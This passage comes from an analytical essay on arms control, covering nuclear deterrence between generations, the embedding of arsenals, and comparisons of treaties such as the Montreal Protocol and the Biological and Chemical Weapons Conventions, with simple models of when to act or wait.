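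The second part concerns who benefits from nuclear weapons and who bears the risk. Many people believe that the weapons make major wars rarer but would make a war much worse if deterrence failed. Suppose that without them the chance of a great-power war is 2% a year, and that such a war does 1 unit of harm, all of it to people then alive. With them, the chance is 0.2% a year, but the war does 5 units of harm to the living and 45 to people not yet born. The living then face an expected loss of 0.002 × 5 = 0.01 a year with the weapons and 0.02 without them, so they prefer to keep them. When people not yet born are included, the expected loss with the weapons is 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 a year, five times as high as without them. The next generation faces the same choice with the same figures, so it keeps the weapons too.

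Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good" because its benefits come early and its harms come later. Later generations cannot offer the living anything in return for disarming, so no negotiation can correct the imbalance. Even a world with only two nuclear-armed states would have this problem.

The incentive to keep nuclear weapons depends on nuclear war being rare. In the example, the living stop gaining from the weapons once the chance of nuclear war exceeds 0.4% a year. Rendall suggests that the true risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, which could put it above or below that threshold. At 1% a year, the living would lose 0.05 a year, more than twice their loss without the weapons. A higher estimate of the risk therefore weakens Rendall's case that keeping the weapons is in the selfish interest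 of the people who keep them.

### What the public believes

Opinion surveys add to this difficulty, because many people say they expect nuclear war to affect them personally. The evidence that Rendall collects includes the following:

- American surveys in the 1980s implied that people put their chance of dying in a nuclear attack at about one in three.
- Two online surveys in 2018 found Americans estimating the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetimes at close to 50%.
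- Between 75% and 80% of Russians in polls from 2015, 2016 and 2018 agreed that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would lead to human extinction.

People with these beliefs are not content to leave the danger to their descendants, yet few of them act on their beliefs. In a study at the University of New Hampshire, 44% of students put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or more. Over half reported some involvement in social and political causes, but only 12% reported involvement in issues directly related to the nuclear arms race. In spring 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans still named inflation as the country's most serious problem.

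Rendall's explanation is procrastination. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they hadn't chosen nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment, inflation and budget cuts mattered now. Americans and Russians also tend to think multilateral disarmament is desirable but not feasible, largely because they expect other countries to prevent it.

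This psychological account fits the surveys better than the selfish calculation does, although the answers should not be taken too literally. Rendall notes that asking people about nuclear war may itself make them anxious, and cites research in which 39% of Europeans at least partly agreed that they had never seriously worried about nuclear war, while 80% at least partly agreed that the prospect frightened them.

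Neither version implies that agreement gets harder with time. Each generation has about the same reason to put off the problem. This could explain why states have kept nuclear weapons for eighty years, but the obstacle would be no greater for a government that wanted to disarm in 2026 than for one in 1956. Gorbachev was an exception to this pattern of delay. Rendall attributes his overtures partly to economic trouble and partly to deep concern about nuclear war, and faults the West for giving lasting peace less priority than it had given to winning the Cold War.

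Rendall extends the argument to climate engineering. Governments could spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to avoid some warming now while continuing to burn fossil fuels. But if a nuclear war or a severe pandemic interrupted the spraying, temperatures would rise sharply. A low chance of interruption each year would encourage every government to carry on. The parallel is close because the benefits come at once and the worst harm probably falls on later generations.

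The parallel with AI is looser. Many writers treat advanced AI as a transition risk, but Rendall doubts the danger would end with the transition, since keeping AI systems aligned with human aims may be a continuing task. If each advance brings large profits and a small risk of disaster, companies may always be tempted to take one more step. However, if the main danger arrives within a few years, it threatens people alive now, who have a selfish reason to prevent it.

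### How an arsenal becomes embedded

The incentives Rendall describes explain why states do not want to give up nuclear weapons. Walker (2020), in *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, explains why giving them up becomes harder after a certain point. He separates three degrees of resistance to change. *Entrenchment* is resistance a state can still overcome, *embeddedness* is entrenchment that has hardened and is very difficult to reverse, and *permanence* means that reversal is impossible within a human timeframe. He considers nuclear arsenals embedded but not permanent.

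A state becomes embedded by crossing a threshold that has six marks:

1. It builds an industry to produce the weapons, along with the bases and command systems to operate them.
2. Its armed forces and diplomats include the weapons in their plans.
3. Its rivals respond, and their response justifies further weapons.
4. The weapons become part of the nation's image of itself.
5. The government develops a public story about why the weapons are necessary and right, and officials who question it risk losing their influence.
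6. Other states, especially the great powers, accept the weapons as a fact and stop trying to reverse them.

The first three resemble increasing returns, and the last two show that institutions can be locked in as well as hardware. Recognition is a particular difficulty for diplomacy, because negotiating with a state as a nuclear power may help confirm that status. Trump described the effect of this lock-in after the Shenzhen meeting, as quoted by the European Council on Foreign Relations: "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them."

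Some governments have cancelled unfinished weapons programmes, but Walker finds none that disarmed, or nearly did, once its nuclear forces were fully established. The apparent exception is South Africa, which by his count had made seven warheads before dismantling them around 1990. Walker classes it as only entrenched, not yet fully established, because it had not fitted the warheads for military use and did not show the six marks. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes.

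This claim could become circular. If we conclude that any state that disarms was never fully embedded, no case could count against the claim. The six marks reduce this risk because an observer can check most of them before knowing whether a state will disarm. But only nine states have nuclear weapons now, and most of them face armed rivals, so it is hard to tell whether embeddedness or continuing fear keeps the weapons in place.

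The evidence for the threshold is stronger. In the 1960s and 1970s, the six states that diplomats most feared might build the bomb were Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Three have nuclear weapons today and three do not. Governments have thus turned back fairly often before or near the threshold, but never from well beyond it. An agreement aimed at states that are still developing a weapon has a much better chance of success than one aimed at states that have organised their defence around it.

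### Taking a weapons complex apart

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), an article that applies the sociology of technology to nuclear weapons, treats a weapons programme as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs. To maintain this system, governments have to fund it, engineers have to refurbish the warheads, and experienced staff have to train new recruits. The article argues that if these efforts lapse for long enough, the system breaks down and becomes increasingly difficult to rebuild.

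Much of the skill needed to build nuclear weapons is *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. When weapons designers retire without successors, a later government may have the drawings but still have to relearn much of the craft. Each year without weapons work makes rearming harder, so the dependence on habit that keeps an arsenal in place could eventually help keep a country disarmed.

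The difficult period comes at the start. A government that dismantled its warheads but kept the components, factories and staff could rearm quickly. Its rivals would know this and might keep their own factories ready, and in a crisis each state would have a reason to rebuild first. Closing everything, including civil reactors and enrichment plants, would be much harder to reverse, but it would conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear energy that the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* adopts a distinction between adequate irreversibility, which states can work towards, and total irreversibility, which they cannot reach because a determined state could probably always build the bomb again.

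This helps with one of the problems of 1946. If a state would need ten years to rearm instead of six months, its rivals risk less by disarming first. But the evidence for the whole process is thin. The article's main case is the American weapons complex after the Cold War, which shrank but did not close. The article acknowledges that applying this case to full disarmament is speculative, because no established nuclear power has tried to disarm completely.

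### What went better than expected

Defenders of nuclear weapons argue that deterrence may have prevented a third world war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly despite decades of hostility, and fear of escalation is a plausible reason. If these defenders are right, the failure to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946 may have saved many lives so far.

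The long peace is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it seems. Rendall notes that great-power wars have averaged about two a century in the modern era. If the chance of one is 2% a year, the chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without one is 0.98^81, or about 19%, even if nuclear weapons had no effect. The absence of nuclear war is even less informative. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years would be 44%. The record is more likely if the risk is very low, but we cannot conclude from it that deterrence is safe enough to rely on for centuries.

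Someone who accepts that deterrence works could still favour much smaller arsenals. *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* (Rendall 2007) recommends that Russia and the United States "slash their arsenals", because a small force should deter an attack about as well as a large one and would do less damage if deterrence failed.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by more than 80%, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 in the mid-2020s, even though more states had them. This is strong evidence that embedded arsenals can change. Treaties caused only part of this fall. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each withdrew thousands of short-range weapons by announcement, without a treaty, which spared them negotiation and ratification. But both countries still had all six of Walker's marks after the reductions, and 12,000 warheads are still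 enough for a catastrophe.

Proliferation also fell short of early fears. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. In 1975 there were about six. Those efforts, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises to defend allies that did without the bomb, may have worked. Fewer governments may also have wanted the bomb than Kennedy assumed. These explanations are hard to separate because the states most willing to sign the treaty were often the ones least interested in building a bomb.

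The number of nuclear-armed states grew slowly. It reached nine with North Korea's first test in 2006 and was still nine twenty years later, so those years added no new nuclear-armed parties to the negotiations. The dispute that now blocks new limits on the largest arsenals arose because China, a nuclear power since 1964, began to build far more weapons.

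## What other technology treaties show

Nuclear weapons are only one case, and few other inventions matter as much to the states that own them. Six other treaties allow a comparison of timing and of how many states had the relevant capabilities. Few states could do much harm in the areas covered by the Antarctic Treaty (1959), the Outer Space Treaty (1967) and the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD, 1977), which bans turning the weather and other natural processes into weapons. Many more states could make or use what the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), the Montreal Protocol (1987) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) restrict.

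### Six treaties compared

| Treaty | Capable states at the time | Entrenchment | Who could block it | What states agreed | As membership grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 12 with research programmes there, 3 of them nuclear-armed | Weak, apart from seven territorial claims | Any of the 12 | No military bases, weapons tests or nuclear explosions; open inspection | Almost 60 members; mining ban added in 1991; some later proposals blocked |
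| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 2 leading powers, plus France on a small scale | Weak for weapons in orbit | The United States and the Soviet Union | No nuclear weapons in orbit; no territorial claims | Over 110 members; three more treaties by 1975, none since that the main space powers have joined |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A few with weapons programmes, many with the necessary skills | Weak in the West, growing in the Soviet Union | The two superpowers then, any member now | Complete ban, no inspectors | About 190 members; inspection talks failed in 2001 |
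| ENMOD, 1977 | Many could seed clouds; none could cause the worst effects feared | Weak | The United States and the Soviet Union | No hostile use with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | About 80 members; no stronger rules |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A few main producers, users almost everywhere | Strong | The United States and the European Community | Rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals | Every country a member; full phase-outs, more chemicals, a fund |
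| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Dozens with a suitable industry | Strong, with about 70,000 tonnes in stock | Any of about 40 negotiating states | Complete ban, destruction of stocks, inspectors | 193 members; declared stocks destroyed by 2023; some members still use such weapons |

Among these six treaties, having fewer capable states did not lead to more restraint. The Antarctic, space and environmental treaties mostly banned things that nobody was doing. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention made states give up things they had in large quantities, although both came late and involved many states.

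Early rules were not always shallow, however. The Antarctic Treaty lets any voting member inspect any station on the continent at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1959, while it was resisting inspections of its own territory in the talks on a nuclear test ban. It had nothing to hide in Antarctica, so it risked little by allowing inspections there. What a government stands to lose seems to explain the difference better than the date or the number of parties.

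The later history of the Antarctic Treaty shows that a veto can also strengthen a rule. In 1988 its members agreed on a convention that would have allowed regulated mining. Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the members banned mining instead. Until 2048 they can change that ban only by unanimous agreement. In the separate commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean, the need for unanimity now makes new protections harder to adopt. The commission created a large marine reserve in the Ross Sea in 2016, but China and Russia have since blocked others.

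ENMOD is the clearest case of an early ban that required states to give up little. The United States had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to flood enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War, but nobody could steer hurricanes or set off earthquakes. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1975, and the final treaty bans only hostile techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean a period of months, or about a season. Members have never tightened these thresholds and have not met to review the treaty since 1992. This could be lock-in of a weak rule, but lack of interest explains it equally well. The treaty also allows peaceful uses, so it would not stop a government from cooling the planet with no hostile aim, even if its neighbours suffered.

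### Why the Montreal Protocol got stricter as it grew

The Montreal Protocol is the strongest evidence that an agreement can add parties and still tighten its rules. In 1987 rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, by the late 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to stop using these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Membership grew quickly in the same years. The protocol has now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

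Much of the explanation is that production was concentrated. The United States and the European Community made most of the world's CFCs, and one American company, DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments could therefore control output at a limited number of factories without monitoring everyone who owned a refrigerator.

These companies were also well placed to sell the replacements. While the old chemicals remained legal and cheap, few customers would pay more for new ones, so investing in substitutes was financially risky. A binding limit removed much of that risk. DuPont had opposed regulation for years, but in 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

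The United States, the largest user, also had a reason to act alone. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans of cutting these chemicals would be more than fifty times the costs, even if no other country joined in. Most of the benefit came from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, a number nobody can estimate accurately, but even a tenth of the estimated benefit would have justified the policy. This is close to what Olson called a privileged group, in which one member is willing to pay for the shared benefit alone.

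Trade rules gave other governments a reason to join. Members could not buy the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later could not sell to them either. Suppose there are 100 equal states, joining costs a state 3, and members and non-members stop trading with each other, which costs each state 0.1 for every trading partner it loses. If 30 of the other 99 have joined, a state loses 3 by staying out and 3 + 6.9 = 9.9 by joining, so it stays out. If 80 have joined, it loses 8 by staying out and 3 + 1.9 = 4.9 by joining, so it joins. Joining becomes the better choice once 65 of the others are members.

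Joining then becomes more attractive as membership grows, the reverse of the pollution model. But the same rule would discourage joining if the treaty began with only a few minor countries. The protocol's first members accounted for most of the world's consumption, so it probably started large enough to make joining worthwhile.

China and India could still have undermined the Montreal Protocol, because their very large populations would soon buy refrigerators. Both refused to join without help with the cost of switching to other chemicals. In 1990 members set up a Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got about ten extra years to phase out the main ozone-depleting chemicals.

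The fund pays for factories to change equipment and for countries to train technicians and check imports. In July 2026 the UN Industrial Development Organization reported that its latest batch of 43 projects, in 22 countries, would cost $14 million. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* adds that some Brazilian companies were converting more production lines at their own expense. This claim comes from the organisation that runs the projects, but one would expect companies to do this when substitutes become competitive.

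In 2016 members extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. This extension, the Kigali Amendment, commits them to cut HFC consumption by about 80% by 2047. HFCs had made the first agreement easier as a substitute for CFCs, but members later had to negotiate limits on HFCs too, among many more states.

That work is now under financial strain. When members met in Kigali again in November 2026, a technical panel estimated that the fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The fund had received a record $965 million for the previous three years. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that members approved $695 million. If so, they provided little more than half of the panel's lowest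 estimate. However, the figure may be a misprint, because it has the same digits as the earlier $965 million.

The Montreal Protocol's success owed much to its subject, as comparisons with nearly the same member states show. Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone, and KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* lists its rising emissions among the remaining threats. Much of it comes from fertiliser, which millions of farmers spread and cannot easily replace. The governments that phased out CFCs have not agreed to limit nitrous oxide under the protocol. Almost the same governments attend the UN climate talks, where in November 2026 they failed to reach consensus on the main political decision. Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, pointed out that they did agree on adaptation and other subjects. The number of states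 hardly varies in these comparisons, so it cannot explain the different results.

The Montreal Protocol is a less useful model for weapons. A country that kept making CFCs after others stopped gained little and lost trade, but a state might accept a trade ban in order to be the only one with a weapon. Weapons can also have substitutes, and armies give up one kind more readily if another does the same job, but the substitute may be just as dangerous.

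### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

States agreed to ban biological weapons before most of them had any. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969, and Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because talks on chemical weapons had stalled. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

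Negotiators reached agreement quickly by leaving out inspections, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The low military value of biological weapons also made monitoring seem less essential. Trager uses this to explain why, of the two conventions, only the chemical one has inspectors, since armies considered chemical weapons more effective on the battlefield and so had more to fear from cheating.

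The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that defectors, rather than the convention's own procedures, exposed the programme. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The Council has never investigated a complaint. In 2022 Russia asked for an inquiry into laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support, and only China voted with it.

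A lack of inspectors also makes it hard for an innocent state to clear itself. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026) reports that he offered no documentary evidence. No independent body had a standing right to inspect the laboratories and settle the matter.

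Governments tried to fix this after the Cold War. From 1995 they negotiated a binding protocol that would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them. The talks stopped after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that visits could expose commercial and biodefence secrets without reliably catching violators, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe in small equipment and destroy the evidence quickly.

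This failure is weak evidence that agreement gets harder as more states take part. Well over 100 states belonged to the convention by 2001, but the objection that ended the talks came from the most powerful one, which would also have had to agree to any treaty among a small group. It is also unclear whether an opportunity was lost in 1972. The Soviet Union refused inspections then, and waiting for its consent would have meant at least fifteen more years without a ban. If an opportunity was missed, it was in the 1990s, when more states belonged but relations among the great powers were better.

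### The latest attempt to strengthen the convention

In 2022 members agreed to try again and set up a working group on seven subjects, including scientific advice, assistance and verification. They allotted it 60 days of meetings over four years. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2025 it failed to agree on a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), a meeting report by the independent observer Richard Guthrie.

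The group made more progress in 2026. Delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 75% of the draft by the end of a session in February and 93.5% by the end of another in August. These figures are a poor guide to the chance of success, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional and one unresolved dispute could block the whole report. Only five working days remained, from 7 to 11 December. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, as warning that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

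Guthrie found that a large majority of delegations supported the package and only a few were holding it up. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two that had objected at recent sessions. In August, the United States also questioned wording about legally binding verification and opposed letting outside bodies such as the European Union pay into an assistance fund. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to restrict exports.

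Even if governments adopted the draft in full, the convention would still have no inspectors. The draft would create one body to review science and another to organise assistance, but on verification it mainly sets out what members should discuss later. Governments were still negotiating that agenda twenty-five years after the protocol failed.

The working group's experience also suggests that governments do not always learn with time. Before 2022, diplomats had worked hard to learn how scientific advice works in other treaties. By early 2026, routine reassignments had left perhaps only a handful of them in the room, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). New delegates may have to relearn what their predecessors knew, while laboratories become more capable every year. Learning makes agreement easier only if an institution preserves the knowledge,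 and the biological convention has few staff to do so.

The Chemical Weapons Convention helps separate the effect of membership size from that of voting rules. It has about as many members as the biological convention, but its members can decide substantive questions by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the convention's inspectors identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Under the biological working group's rule, a single objection could have stopped the change. This suggests that the number of members is less of an obstacle than the number who hold a veto, at least once a strong treaty exists.

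But governments first had to agree on that voting rule and on the inspectors, which they did in unusually favourable circumstances. In 1987 the Soviet Union, under Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted the principle of short-notice inspections, and the Cold War ended while the negotiations continued. Chemical companies helped design inspections that would protect their secrets. By then the biological convention had been in force for over a decade. If its members had waited until then, they might have got a stronger treaty or none at all.

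The chemical convention also shows the limits of inspection. Inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stocks, but Syria hid part of its programme and continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and said that the norm against chemical weapons was under greater pressure than at any time since states signed the convention. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* comes from a government in open dispute with Russia over these matters, though it cites an investigation whose methods the convention's staff had endorsed.

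An inspectorate also depends on its members' payments. Russia's state news agency, TASS, reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) that the head of the inspectorate told members they still owed about €20 million for 2026, a quarter of its budget. She asked all divisions to pause operational work from December 1. A member can therefore weaken inspection by paying late, without changing or leaving the treaty.

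### Outer space as a test of lock-out

Outer space looks like a good example of an opportunity that closed. The Soviet Union and the United States carried out almost all launches in the 1960s, though France put a small satellite into orbit in 1965. The UN committee that worked on the Outer Space Treaty had 28 members. By 2019 it had 92, according to Rhodes and Kemp. Between 1967 and 1975, governments concluded that treaty and three more agreements, on rescuing astronauts, paying for damage and registering objects in orbit. Since then, they have not concluded a binding space treaty that all the main space powers have joined.

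The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but the superpowers gave up little by agreeing to it. A bomb in orbit is harder to aim and control than one on a missile, and both governments had declared in 1963 that they did not intend to put any there. The treaty did not restrict missiles that pass through space, or non-nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union later deployed a nuclear missile designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. The United States did not treat this as a violation, since no warhead had gone into orbit.

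The treaty also bars countries from claiming territory in space. Rhodes and Kemp find that this principle and the idea that space should benefit humanity are widely accepted and have strong moral force. Turning them into rules about profits was much harder. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for an international system to manage lunar resources once mining became feasible, but fewer than twenty states belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. The agreement came only twelve years after the first treaty, when few newcomers could reach the Moon, so its failure probably had more to do with the subject of profits than with the number of capable states.

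A ban on weapons that attack satellites is the best candidate for lock-out. The Soviet Union had such a weapon in the 1970s and the United States was developing one. They held three rounds of talks in 1978 and 1979 but disagreed about what to restrict, including whether the American space shuttle counted as a weapon. The talks did not resume after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Only two governments were negotiating, so the difficulty of getting many countries to agree cannot explain this failure.

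The two governments later limited their anti-satellite tests without a treaty. The Soviet Union stopped its tests after 1982 and announced a moratorium the next year. The United States destroyed a satellite in 1985, after which Congress barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet moratorium continued. Neither country destroyed another satellite for over two decades. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States destroyed a satellite in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021.

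Anti-satellite missiles support the claim that agreements get harder as more countries are involved better than most cases do, because a newcomer, China, ended a restraint that the original powers had kept. A treaty in the 1980s would have needed two signatures, while one signed now would need at least four to cover the countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles. Armies also depend much more on satellites now, which makes satellites better targets. Still, a two-party treaty would not have bound China. It might have set a rule that China found hard to break, or China might have ignored it.

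It is just as uncertain whether such a treaty was attainable. Both governments had been willing to negotiate and later to stop testing, which makes it a more plausible missed chance than the Baruch Plan. But the United States was planning missile defences that might use similar technology, and wanted to keep that option open. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by treaty in 1972 to ban missile defences in space, but the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. The ban's end did not depend on new states joining the talks.

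More recent proposals fail mainly because the major powers want different rules. Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The United States objected that nobody could verify it and that it left out weapons launched from the ground, such as the one China had tested. In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive missile tests against satellites, and the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on other states to do the same. This narrower rule is fairly easy to verify, since radar can detect the debris, but Russia and China, whose weapons it was meant to restrict, voted against it.

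The 1967 Outer Space Treaty may have secured a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit that governments would not agree to today. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban, two months after American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied this and said it wanted a ban on all weapons in space. It is still legally bound by the 1967 ban. If governments had waited in 1967 for a ban on all weapons in space, they might now have no ban at all.

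### What such comparisons can show

Lists of treaties leave out negotiations that never began. Suppose 50 dangerous technologies involve few states and another 50 involve many. Governments negotiate on all 50 in the first group and succeed with 25. They expect most talks in the second group to fail, so they negotiate only on the ten most promising technologies and succeed with six. A researcher who compares negotiations will find a success rate of 50% with few states and 60% with many. Across all the technologies, the rates are 50% and 12%. Having many states involved could therefore be a serious obstacle to agreement even if most negotiations among many states succeed.

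The same problem affects lessons drawn only from agreements that exist. Wasil and colleagues studied five security arrangements for lessons about artificial intelligence and concluded that verification is essential. Their comparison of the chemical and biological conventions supports the claim that inspectors help once a treaty is in force. It cannot show how often a demand for inspectors prevents governments from reaching any treaty, because none of the five cases is a negotiation that failed for that reason. The 2001 talks on inspections for biological weapons suggest that such demands can be a serious obstacle to agreement.

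Governments also tend to settle easy problems first. They banned bombs in orbit before weapons against satellites, and weapons they thought were of little use before weapons they relied on. Trager claims that, in general, "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". Chemical weapons and the superpowers' own nuclear arms treaties are partial exceptions, but if he is even roughly right, the problems left for later will be harder however many states are involved. An apparent decline in agreement could then occur because governments have already settled the easy problems.

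Other conditions also changed as the number of states grew. The United Nations had about 80 members in 1959 and 184 in 1993. Over the same years, the superpowers moved from hostility to a partial thaw, back to hostility, and then to the end of the Cold War. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both date from that last period, so they may make large, late negotiations look easier than they usually are. Four yes-or-no factors (few or many states, good or bad relations, weak or strong entrenchment, and weapon or civilian product) produce 16 possible combinations, of which six treaties can cover at most six.

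The six treaties are not independent cases either. The Outer Space Treaty borrowed ideas from the Antarctic Treaty, and the chemical weapons inspectorate was modeled on the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention obliged its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. A weak early treaty may therefore have helped to produce a strong one on a different subject, while staying weak itself. Scoring each treaty separately leaves out this benefit.

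It is also hard to know what would have happened without a treaty. As far as anyone knows, no state has put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but the superpowers had little use for one there. Trager accepts that nobody can be very certain which biological weapons states would have built without the convention, though he thinks they would probably have used them more. Comparing decisions by the same group of states avoids some of these problems. The same governments considered CFCs and nitrous oxide in the same years, and they phased out CFCs, which a few companies made and could replace, but not nitrous oxide.

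## Agreeing early, with rules that can be revised

Governments that sign early can sometimes revise their first rules. The Montreal Protocol began with modest cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, which its members soon tightened. Limits are also easier to accept before armies and industries depend on a technology. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, had never built the nuclear weapons they agreed to forgo. The main drawback of signing early is that negotiators who don't yet know how a technology will cause harm may restrict the wrong thing, and their successors may be unable to correct it.

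### A test for acting or waiting

Suppose governments can reach an agreement worth 1 today. If they wait ten years, there is a probability *h* that they can no longer reach any agreement. Otherwise, they use what they have learned to reach one worth 1 + *g*. The expected value of waiting is therefore (1 − *h*)(1 + *g*), and waiting is better only if this exceeds 1. If *h* is 20% and *g* is 15%, the expected value is 0.8 × 1.15 = 0.92, so they should agree now. With the same *h*, waiting would be better only if ten years of learning improved the agreement by more than 25%.

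This test overstates the value of waiting if the technology is already dangerous, because it ignores the harm that an agreement could prevent in the meantime. If only the next 50 years count, waiting gives up ten of them, and its value falls to 0.92 × 0.8, or about 0.74. There is no such loss for a transition risk more than ten years away. The test also assumes that governments could agree now. In 1946 they almost certainly could not, so waiting risked little.

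Nobody has measured *h* or *g* for any technology, and a government that dislikes limits has a reason to exaggerate how much could be learned from more research. The test still shows what supporters of delay have to believe.

It also assumes that the early agreement never improves. With *g* at 15%, this doesn't change the decision, since acting is better anyway. But if the early agreement is so poor that a later one would be three times as good, waiting is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and governments should wait if signing now would block the better agreement.

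If signing the poor agreement now leaves a probability *r* of getting the better one later, signing is worth 1 + 2*r*. Waiting gives governments an 80% chance of the better agreement and is worth 2.4. Signing is therefore worth more when *r* is above 70%, meaning that it lowers the chance of the better agreement by less than ten percentage points. In general, the largest acceptable drop is *h* ÷ *g*. The worse the early agreement, the more its value depends on how easily governments can revise it. The following designs are meant to make revision easier.

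### Framework conventions

A *framework convention* sets out aims, duties to share research and a schedule of meetings, and leaves limits to later treaties called protocols. In 1985 governments could not agree on limits for CFCs, so they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which required no cuts. They agreed to keep negotiating, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

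The design lets governments start before they know what to restrict. It fails when they join the framework but not the protocols that follow, since each protocol requires their consent again. The UN climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required cuts only from richer countries, and the United States never ratified it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *Risky Business* that climate summits are valuable even when their results are weak, because they keep governments talking and accountable within a common framework. That is a fair reply to the claim that the meetings achieve nothing. But continued talks justify an early framework only if they make later limits more likely, or at least not much less likely. The ozone and climate conventions both began with a framework but had very different results, so the design alone does not determine whether later limits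 become more likely.

### Review conferences

A treaty can require its members to meet at fixed intervals and ask whether it is working. This gives reformers a date to prepare for, like the anniversaries that Manulak studied. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had review conferences since 1975, normally every five years. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* describes how American officials in 1967 hoped that the promise of a review would reconcile other countries to a permanent treaty. They told some allies that states without nuclear weapons could use the conference to ask the nuclear powers whether the treaty was leading to disarmament.

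NPT members cannot compel answers to their questions, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. The conference of April and May 2026 ended without one. SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026) reports that this was the third conference in a row to do so, a first in the treaty's 56 years. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *No outcome no excuse* notes that governments rejected even weakened language.

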